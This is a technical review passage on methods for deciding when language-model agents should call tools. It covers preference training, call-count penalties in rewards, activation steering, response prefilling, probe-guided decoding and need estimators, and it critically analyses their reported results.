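A supervised example shows a good response but not the mistake to avoid. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form, training reduces

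−log σ(β[log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))]).

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives response y, π₀(y) is that probability before training, and y₊ and y₋ are the preferred and rejected responses. σ is the function that linear probes use, and β is a constant. The expression gets smaller as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Some pairs can therefore discourage needless calls, and others can discourage missed calls.

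Ross and colleagues used a related method, reward-aware preference optimization. In their When2Call pairs, the preferred response was a tool call in 4,500 cases, a follow-up question in 3,000 and a statement that the model couldn't answer in 3,000. They added pairs that ranked a correct call above one with missing or wrong arguments. The table compares this method with supervised training.

| Model and training | Calls when no tool fits | Correct calls when a tool fits | When2Call F1 |
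|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, public sets only | 58.9% | 57.9% | 29.7 |
| 4B, with supervised examples | 32.5% | 51.7% | 48.1 |
| 4B, with preference pairs | 22.6% | 54.0% | 51.0 |
| 8B, public sets only | 63.7% | 62.2% | 31.9 |
| 8B, with supervised examples | 39.0% | 57.5% | 49.4 |
| 8B, with preference pairs | 21.9% | 62.5% | 52.4 |

After training on preference pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model made about two-thirds fewer calls when no tool fitted and was just as good at making the correct call when one did. This is good evidence that retraining can reduce one error without increasing the other. It is stronger evidence than the gain on When2Call, because the training examples there resembled the test questions.

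However, the score for correct calls covers both the decision to call and the arguments. Training on the pairs with faulty arguments may have made the model better at filling in arguments, which could hide an increase in missed calls. The preference data also had a different mix of examples, so the advantage over supervised training may not come from the method alone. These results don't cover redundant calls or abilities other than tool use.

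Yin and colleagues applied DPO to a model already trained on SynTool to reason and call tools. The preference pairs favored admitting that a necessary tool was missing over inventing the tool and its output, and calling the tool when it was available over refusing to answer. The hallucination rate fell from 90.2% to 55.8% with no tool and from 100% to 71.4% with an irrelevant one, but the SynTool reward also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

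DPO therefore undid about 62% of the increase in hallucinations but lost almost half of the earlier training's gains on the tasks. Yin and colleagues conclude that the model became less effective even where tools were appropriate. They don't count missed calls separately, so the lower reward could also come from worse arguments in the calls or worse use of the results.

Zeng and colleagues used DPO to reduce redundant calls. They ran models 1,024 times on each problem in GSM8K's training set and paired correct solutions that used few calls, such as none or one, with solutions to the same problem that used many. After training, ReTool-32B took 82.8% fewer tool-call turns, and its accuracy rose by about 3%. Qwen3-8B took 22.7% fewer, and its accuracy rose by about 1%. ReTool-32B had averaged about three calls on easy problems, so it had many to cut.

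These pairs always favour fewer calls, so they can't teach a model when it needs another one. On the 2024 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B's calls fell from 1.9 to 1.4 per problem and its accuracy fell from 43.3% to 33.3%. On the 2025 problems, its calls rose from 1.2 to 1.5 and its accuracy rose from 26.7% to 33.3%. Each year has only 30 problems, so chance could explain both changes, but we would also expect them if the model had needed some of the calls it stopped making. Zeng and colleagues measured calls and accuracy on maths problems but not missed calls or unrelated abilities.

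### Charging for calls

The direct remedy for an outcome-only reward is to include the cost of calls. Zeng and colleagues did this with a balanced reward for a response with n tool calls:

- 1 − 0.05n if the final answer is correct, with n capped at 16
- −1 if it is wrong

They also treated a correct answer with the fewest calls as ideal and gave it a reward of 1. In the egg example, the three-call answer would now score 0.85 and the answer without calls would score 1, so training would favour making no calls.

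The penalty is small enough to keep useful calls worthwhile. Ignoring the special treatment of ideal answers, suppose a model is correct with probability p₀ without a call and p₁ with one. Its expected reward is 2p₀ − 1 without the call and 1.95p₁ − 1 with it, so calling gives a higher expected reward if p₁ is more than about 1.026 times p₀. A model that is right 80% of the time without a call should therefore make one if the call raises its accuracy above about 82%. A correct answer still scores 0.2 after 16 calls, far more than a wrong answer.

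Zeng and colleagues took their 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, which had already had outcome-only training, and trained them further with this reward. The table gives accuracy, with calls per problem in brackets.

| Model and reward | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, outcome-only | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| 7B, balanced | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
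| 32B, outcome-only | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
| 32B, balanced | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

Zeng and colleagues report that calls fell by an average of 66.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% for the 32-billion one, while average accuracy changed by only about a point. The reductions were somewhat selective. The 7-billion model cut its calls by 86% on GSM8K, where it seldom needed them, and by 49% on the 2024 AIME problems, where it lost about 4 points of accuracy. That loss might reflect missed calls or chance.

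A follow-up experiment in the same paper showed a much smaller reduction in calls. With the same group size of 32 attempts per problem, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 4.72 calls, 8% fewer than the 5.11 under the outcome-only reward. Zeng and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also tested only maths with a Python interpreter, and acknowledge that the findings may not apply to search engines or other tools.

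Yang and colleagues penalised only unneeded calls. They used GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether a competent model could have answered without the tool. If so, they subtracted 0.5 from the reward, half the amount given for a correct answer. This nearly eliminated the searches triggered by irrelevant cues. Searches remained on at most 0.3% of maths problems, and accuracy on maths held up.

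The results don't show what happened to factual questions that needed a search. A mistaken judge could do serious harm on these questions, because a useful call that it labels as unneeded increases the expected reward only if the call raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points. The judge also applies the same standard to every model, so it may penalise a weak model for a call that only a stronger model could do without.

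The timing of a penalty matters too. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) discusses OTC, an earlier method whose reward also combines correctness with the number of calls. It warns that a strong penalty early in training may discourage a model from trying its tools at all, so that it never learns when they help. Zeng and colleagues avoided part of this risk by adding their penalty after the models had learned to use the interpreter.

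A single penalty also can't suit every application. *CARE-PO* (2026) describes a method for adjusting how many calls an agent makes, based on what the task requires and how much the developer is willing to spend. In long tasks, a call adds processing even after it finishes, because its result stays in the context and the model processes it again on every later turn. If a 1,000-token result arrives on turn 5 of a 20-turn task, the model processes 15,000 extra tokens over the remaining 15 turns.

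At the setting that made fewer calls, the method cut calls to between a quarter and a half of their previous number on four sets of multi-step questions not used in training. Success rates held steady or rose for the models with 4 and 27 billion parameters but fell for the 9-billion model, so the effect on success didn't simply follow model size. Success rates and call counts alone can't show whether the 9-billion model skipped calls it needed or made worse use of the calls it still made.

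## Correcting the decision from the model's internal state

Retraining changes a model's weights, so it can affect every response. A probe can instead estimate from the hidden state at the end of the prompt whether a request needs a tool, and software can then change the decision for that request alone. Several methods do this, and they differ mainly in how firmly the estimate controls the output, from slightly adjusting the hidden state to setting the first token.

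### Nudging the hidden state

Wang and colleagues call their method the Activation Steering Adapter (ASA). It adds a steering vector to the hidden state when a request seems to need a tool and subtracts it when the request seems not to. As in their test of the trigger token's logit, the vector is the average hidden state for requests that need a tool (μ₊) minus the average for those that don't (μ₋):

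v = μ₊ − μ₋.

They calculate one global vector from all the requests and another for each of four domains (mathematics, code, search and translation), then scale each vector to a length of 1. They also train a router, which is a linear classifier that predicts a request's domain, and a linear probe for each domain. For a new request, ASA works as follows:

1. The model processes the prompt, and the software reads the hidden state h of the last token at the chosen layer.
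2. The router predicts the domain, and that domain's probe estimates the probability p that the request needs a tool.
3. The software combines the domain vector with the global one: u = v_domain + β × v_global, where β sets the weight of the global vector.
4. A gate g takes the value +1 if p > τ, −1 if p < 1 − τ, and 0 in between.
5. The software replaces h with h + g × α × u, where α is the strength, and the model continues as usual.

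If τ is 0.6, for example, ASA leaves the hidden state alone whenever p is between 0.4 and 0.6. When ASA does change it, it does so once, before the first token of the response. The vectors, router and probes take up about 20 kilobytes, compared with about 19 megabytes for the rank-16 LoRA adapter that Wang and colleagues trained.

The next table shows what happened to the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model at different strengths. The counts and d come from the published rates.

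| Strength α | Correct calls (of 96) | Spurious calls (of 96) | Recall | False-positive rate | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 | 14 | 11.5% | 14.6% | −0.15 |
| 1 | 19 | 13 | 19.8% | 13.5% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 32 | 9 | 33.3% | 9.4% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 35 | 10 | 36.5% | 10.4% | 0.91 |
| 4 | 34 | 5 | 35.4% | 5.2% | 1.25 |

ASA reduced both missed and spurious calls, whereas worked examples in the prompt and rank-16 LoRA each reduced missed calls but increased spurious ones. ASA did a little better than Q-LoRA, the best of the fine-tuned versions. But even at a strength of 4, the model missed 62 of the 96 calls it needed to make (about two-thirds).

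The 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved more. Its recall rose from 30% to 51% and its false-positive rate fell from 28% to 6%, which raised d from almost zero to about 1.6. Wang and colleagues had to steer this model at a later layer and with a different strength. Because the 0.5-billion-parameter model never called a tool even when steered, they conclude that steering can strengthen an existing ability to call tools but can't create one.

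### Which parts of the method matter

Wang and colleagues also tested ASA with parts removed or replaced, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model at a strength of 4. In the table, a call is usable if the request needed it and it passed the checks on format, tool name and arguments.

| Version | Correct calls | Spurious calls | Usable calls | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 | 14 | 10 | 0.18 |
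| Full method | 34 | 5 | 27 | 0.50 |
| Correct domain supplied | 34 | 1 | 27 | 0.52 |
| Global vector only | 38 | 8 | 31 | 0.54 |
| Domain vector only | 12 | 21 | 11 | 0.19 |
| Mismatched domain vector | 41 | 11 | 32 | 0.55 |
| Random vector | 10 | 8 | 9 | 0.18 |
| No gate | 35 | 48 | 28 | 0.39 |

Without the gate, ASA adds the vector to every request, and the false-positive rate jumps to 50%. The number of correct calls barely changes, presumably because the full method was already adding the vector to nearly all the requests that needed a tool. The steering vector therefore makes the model more likely to call tools, while the probe distinguishes requests that need a tool from those that don't.

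The random vector didn't add any correct calls, which supports the claim that the direction matters. But it reduced spurious calls from 14 to 8, two-thirds of the reduction the full method achieved. Some of ASA's effect on spurious calls may therefore come simply from disturbing the model, though the counts are small.

The case for domain vectors is weak. Using the global vector alone or a mismatched domain vector produced more correct and usable calls than the full method, and a higher F1. The full method made fewer spurious calls, but if missed and spurious calls are equally bad, the three versions are almost tied, with 67 errors for the full method and 66 for each of the others. Supplying the correct domain reduced the total to 63, so a better router might help slightly.

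Steering also made the calls themselves worse. The model named a permitted tool in 24 of its 25 calls (96%) without steering, but in 29 of 39 (74%) with the full method. The random vector caused no such drop, so general disturbance probably wasn't the cause. Perhaps the extra calls came on requests where the model was less sure which tool to use. If only usable calls count, ASA raised recall from about 10% to 28%.

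Even a usable call can be wrong, because the validator checks its form and not what it computes. In one published example, a user wants the range of a list of numbers. Steering changed the model's response from an explanation in words to a Python call that subtracts the maximum from the minimum. The call received full marks, although it would return −20 instead of 20 for the list 10, 20, 30.

The results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model look stronger, with recall rising from 44% to 72% and the false-positive rate falling from 8.4% to 7.0%. But Wang and colleagues report results at the strength that gave the best F1 in each domain, so these figures probably overstate the method's benefit. More than half of the gain in recall came from mathematics, where recall rose from 29% to 96%. The false-positive rate given for mathematics, 0.13%, is hard to explain. A single unneeded call would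 produce that rate only if about 770 mathematics requests needed no tool, and the whole benchmark has only about 800 such requests across four domains.

### Starting the response for the model

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* takes a different approach, called Probe&Prefill, which leaves the hidden state unchanged and instead writes the first sentence of the response. The paper's necessity probe gives a probability p that the model needs a tool, and the software compares p with a threshold τ:

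- If p < τ, the response begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool."
- If p > τ, it begins "I need to use a tool for this question."

The model continues from that sentence but can still do the opposite. The probe adds less than a millisecond because the model has to process the prompt anyway.

Raising τ can only move requests from the second group to the first, so a higher threshold means fewer calls. The researchers state the opposite when they describe the method, but they give the correct direction in an appendix, and their results confirm it. For Qwen3-14B, raising τ from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced calls on the 2,250 single-step When2Tool tasks from 2,128 to 347 and lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 66.0%.

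The threshold plays the same role as the one in the earlier cost calculation, where calling is worthwhile if p > C_spurious / (C_spurious + C_missed). But the researchers flatten the probe's estimates by halving its raw score z, so that p = σ(z/2). The condition p > τ then becomes

e^z > (τ / (1 − τ))²,

where e^z is the odds that the model needs a tool according to the original score. At τ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 1/81. If the original estimates are accurate, this setting suits a developer who considers a missed call 81 times as bad as a spurious one. At τ = 0.3 the ratio is about 5, and at τ = 0.5 the two errors count equally.

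The paper's main result is for τ = 0.5, where the six models made 38% fewer calls on average and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. Individual results vary widely.

| Model | Calls, default | Calls, Probe&Prefill | Accuracy, default | Accuracy, Probe&Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,709 | 2,128 | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,118 | 1,309 | 89.2% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,211 | 1,227 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
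| Qwen3-32B | 2,404 | 1,155 | 94.1% | 90.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,708 | 2,381 | 79.5% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4,377 | 2,871 | 83.1% | 88.3% |

With Probe&Prefill, the models made on average 0.66 fewer calls per easy task but only 0.24 fewer per hard task, and accuracy on hard tasks fell by 0.8 points. The prompt telling models to use tools sparingly had removed 0.35 calls per hard task and lowered accuracy on those tasks by 11.1 points. Probe&Prefill therefore improved the choice of which tasks get a call, at least for the Qwen models. A lower threshold worked better for the larger Qwen models. At τ = 0.3, Qwen3-14B made 32% fewer calls than by default and was slightly more accurate.

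The Llama models responded differently. Llama 3.1 8B lost about 10 points even at τ = 0.1, where it still made 3,027 calls, so the inserted sentence itself seems to have done harm. A hard version of the method starts the response with the opening of either a tool call or a final answer. With it, at τ = 0.3, the model made 2,969 calls and got 77.9% right. The model did better when simply instructed to use tools sparingly: it made 2,868 calls and got 81.4% right.

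Llama 3.3 70B gained about 5 points, but its results hardly depended on the threshold. At thresholds from τ = 0.1 to τ = 0.9, it made 2,804 to 2,976 calls and got 88% to 89% right. If the probe's choices had caused the gain, changing the threshold should have affected the results more. Inserting one of the two sentences at random would show how much of the gain came from the probe.

The researchers also tested whether simpler signals could replace the probe in choosing which of the same sentences to insert for Qwen3-4B. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe. It was 87.1% when they asked the model whether it could manage without tools and used the probability of "No", and 85.6% when they used the probability of a tool-call token at the start of the response. Asking the model was about 3 points less accurate than the probe but needs no training data.

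### Missed calls, new tasks and real searches

Probe&Prefill can also make a model call tools more often. On the multi-step tasks, where the Llama models had made too few calls, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's calls from 1,005 to 1,361 and its accuracy from 40% to 60%. Llama 3.3 70B's calls rose from 985 to 1,789 and its accuracy from 62% to 80%. Qwen3-4B had made too many calls on the same tasks, and the method cut them from 1,719 to 437 while raising accuracy from 82% to 85%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best threshold for each model from the test results.

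A probe trained on three of the five environments in each category and tested on all five did almost as well as a probe trained on all five. This is a fairly easy test of whether the probe works on unfamiliar tasks, because three of the five test environments in each category were also used for training, and the other two came from the same category. Training a probe only on calculation and testing it on factual lookups would be a harder test.

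The researchers then applied the method to Qwen3-4B on six sets of factual questions from Search-o1, a framework for models that search while they reason. They trained a new probe on half of each set. The table gives accuracy on the other half, with the number of searches in brackets. It includes a prompt that makes tool use mandatory. The paper's summary omits this prompt for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and Bamboogle because it compares Probe&Prefill with a more accurate prompt on those sets.

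| Question set | Default prompt | "Mandatory" prompt | Probe&Prefill, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.8% (263) | 44.8% (252) | 42.0% (248) |
| TriviaQA | 69.6% (344) | 68.8% (289) | 69.2% (275) |
| HotpotQA | 26.0% (802) | 26.0% (367) | 28.8% (404) |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 36.4% (670) | 36.0% (312) | 39.2% (297) |
| Bamboogle | 25.4% (188) | 30.2% (78) | 34.9% (87) |
| MuSiQue | 19.6% (829) | 20.4% (362) | 20.4% (431) |

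Probe&Prefill's largest reduction in searches, 56%, was on 2WikiMultihopQA. But the mandatory prompt cut searches by 53% there without a probe, and it used fewer searches than Probe&Prefill on three of the six sets. With the default prompt, the model searched about three times per question on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, so both methods may mainly have cut repeated searches. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Probe&Prefill was 3.2 points more accurate than the mandatory prompt, or eight questions out of 250. These results are weaker evidence for the probe than those on the single-step tasks.

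### Forcing or blocking the call

Inserted sentences and steering vectors both leave the final decision to the model. Cheng and colleagues instead use their necessity probe's prediction as the decision. The software forces the trigger token when the probe predicts that the model needs a tool, and blocks that token when the probe predicts that it doesn't.

Letting the probe make every decision reduced the mismatch rate on arithmetic by 77% for Qwen3-8B and 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, and on TruthfulQA by 35% and 45%, respectively. The remaining mismatch rates are therefore the probe's error rates, which were given earlier.

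The mismatch rate combines both errors, so it doesn't show how each changed, but the share of problems that need a tool limits how common each could be. About 14% of the arithmetic problems needed a calculator for Qwen3-8B, and the method got 9.4% of all decisions wrong. Even if all the remaining errors were spurious calls, the false-positive rate would be 11%, compared with 45% originally. If they were all missed calls, recall would be only about 35%, compared with 76% originally. Spurious calls therefore fell sharply, but missed calls could have become more common.

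For Llama-3.1-8B, it is instead unclear whether the false-positive rate rose or fell. The model needed the calculator on about 41% of problems, and 14.8% of the method's decisions were wrong. So its recall must have risen from 26% to at least 64%, but its false-positive rate, originally 14%, could now be anywhere from zero to about 25%. These limits assume that the test problems needed a tool about as often as the full set. Publishing the two error rates separately would settle the question.

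Forcing would also remove most of ASA's missed calls, because ASA's probes were almost perfect but its nudge often failed to make the trigger token more likely than the alternatives. A forced marker always appears, but the model still has to write a valid call after it, and ASA's drop in tool-name accuracy suggests that this could be difficult for a small model. Cheng and colleagues counted only decisions, so their results don't show whether the forced calls were valid or whether the answers improved.

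Steering with the action direction isn't a usable correction by itself, because the experiment tested it only on requests where the model was already known to be wrong.

### Choosing where to spend a limited number of calls

Wu and colleagues trained two kinds of estimator to help decide which requests should get a tool call when the number of calls is limited. Both are small neural networks that read the final-layer hidden state at the last token of the prompt. A latent need estimator predicts whether the model will do poorly without the tool, and a latent utility estimator predicts whether the tool will improve the answer. With K calls available, they ranked the requests by one of these predictions and gave a call to the top K. They trained the estimators on four-fifths of the requests and predicted the remaining fifth, repeating this until every request had a prediction.

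The next table shows scores on the entity task with a budget of 200 searches for 500 requests. When the model decides for itself, the budget goes to the first requests on which it tries to search. The last column gives the average score expected from 200 randomly placed searches, calculated from the scores for never searching and always searching.

| Model | Own decisions | Need estimator | Random requests |
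|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Five of the six models scored higher with the need estimator than with their own decisions. GPT-OSS-120B scored the same either way, and made only 150 searches when it decided for itself. For Mistral, the estimator had an AUROC of 0.55 and did no better than random choice. Mistral's score improved because the estimator made it search, which it never did on its own. For the other models, the estimator beat random choice by 0.03 to 0.05.

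Part of the estimator's advantage over the models' own decisions comes from ranking all 500 requests in advance, which the models don't do. A live service would have to decide as requests arrived, for instance by calling the tool whenever the estimate passed a fixed threshold.

Predicting need can lower accuracy when the tool doesn't help. On GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, Mistral used the calculator on 5% of problems and got 51% right. When it followed the need estimator, it used the calculator on 43% of problems and got 43% right. The estimator may have identified the problems that were hard for Mistral, but the calculator made its answers worse overall. Llama 3.2 3B also did better with fewer calls. It got 10% right when the estimator had it call on 86% of problems, and 17% when a budget limited calls to 20%. The other four models gained 1 to 3 points with fewer calls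 than they would have made on their own.

Estimating utility should solve this problem, but utility proved harder to estimate than need. On the three search tasks, the need estimator was reliably better than chance in 15 of 18 combinations of model and task, and the utility estimator in 10. Adding a description of the tool raised the utility estimator's count to 12. Wu and colleagues suggest that a hidden state can indicate what a model knows but contains little about what a search will return or how well the model will use the results. The utility estimators improved on the models' own decisions only slightly and inconsistently.

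### Overruling a yes-or-no answer

*Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* presents an earlier method, MeCo, which asks the model whether it needs a tool and uses a probe on its hidden state to judge whether to trust the answer, without intervening in the tool call. To build the probe, the researchers run the model on the same questions and answers under two instructions, one of which calls for sound self-assessment, and subtract one hidden state from the other. The probe is the first principal component of these differences, which is the direction in which they vary most.

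The probe then scores the first word of the model's answer. Correct "yes" answers tended to score higher than incorrect ones, and correct "no" answers tended to score lower. MeCo therefore uses labelled examples to set separate thresholds for "yes" and "no" answers.

On Huang and colleagues' benchmark, MeCo's probe raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 58% to 74% with a short prompt. Adjusting the threshold on the model's own probability of "yes", which requires no probe, raised it to only 63%. On a test of whether a question needs a search, the two methods performed about equally well, raising the same model's accuracy from 63% to 75% with the adjusted threshold and 76% with MeCo. A better prompt sometimes helped more than either method. Llama 3 70B rose from 69% to 80% with MeCo, but to 85% without it when the prompt explained why tools are useful and gave five examples.

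Fine-tuning improved accuracy more than MeCo did on familiar requests but reduced it on some others. It raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the original benchmark from 58% to 81%, but lowered it from 80% to 61% on new requests that came with a single, possibly irrelevant tool. Adding MeCo recovered about half of that loss.

All these results come from models answering a question about tools, without executing any calls. Cheng and colleagues found that asking such a question first can change a model's later decisions on up to half of the requests, so MeCo's accuracy may not carry over to an agent that executes calls.

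### What each method requires

All five methods read hidden states, which commercial APIs generally don't expose. Wu and colleagues, for example, trained estimators for their six open models but not for GPT-5.5. The methods differ in what else the software must control and in what the researchers measured.

| Method | Further control needed | Labelled data | Main results reported |
|---|---|---|---|
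| ASA | Changing a hidden state | 320 requests for the vectors, plus others for the router and probes | Recall, false-positive rate and validity of calls |
| Probe&Prefill | Writing the start of the response | 900 tasks, each run without tools | Accuracy and number of calls |
| Probe-guided decoding | Forcing or blocking a token | Ten runs without tools on each training problem | Combined error rate |
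| Need estimator | Allowing or refusing a call | 314 to 1,319 requests per task, each run without tools | Quality of answers and number of calls |
| MeCo | Acting on the corrected answer | A small set of example answers, plus labels for the thresholds | Accuracy of yes-or-no answers |

Only ASA's main results give separate rates for missed and spurious calls based on what a model actually wrote. ASA uses the same labels for every model, so it may count some calls as needed that a strong model could do without. Cheng and colleagues used probes to retest the premise behind ASA and MeCo with labels specific to each model, but they didn't repeat ASA's steering, so its error rates come only from the original experiments.

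A change of tools should affect the methods differently. Whether a model needs help doesn't depend on which search engine it has, so in principle a developer can replace the engine and keep the same need probe. A utility estimator would need new labels. ASA needs another vector and probe for each new domain, and an updated router. Wang and colleagues present this as taking fewer resources than retraining, but they didn't test a change of tools. The closest test is MeCo's, where thresholds fitted on one benchmark improved most results on another with different tools. A new model is a bigger problem for every method, because a probe's weights fit the hidden states of only one model.

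None of these experiments measured unrelated abilities, such as writing or following instructions. The risk of harming them is probably lowest for probe-guided decoding and the need estimators, which leave a response unchanged whenever their decision matches the model's own. Probe&Prefill adds a sentence to every response, and Llama 3.1 8B's 10-point loss shows that this can hurt performance. ASA alters the hidden state whenever its probe's confidence is high, even if the request has nothing to do with tools, such as a request for a poem. A simple check would be to run ordinary writing and reasoning tests with the steering on and compare the answers with the original model's.
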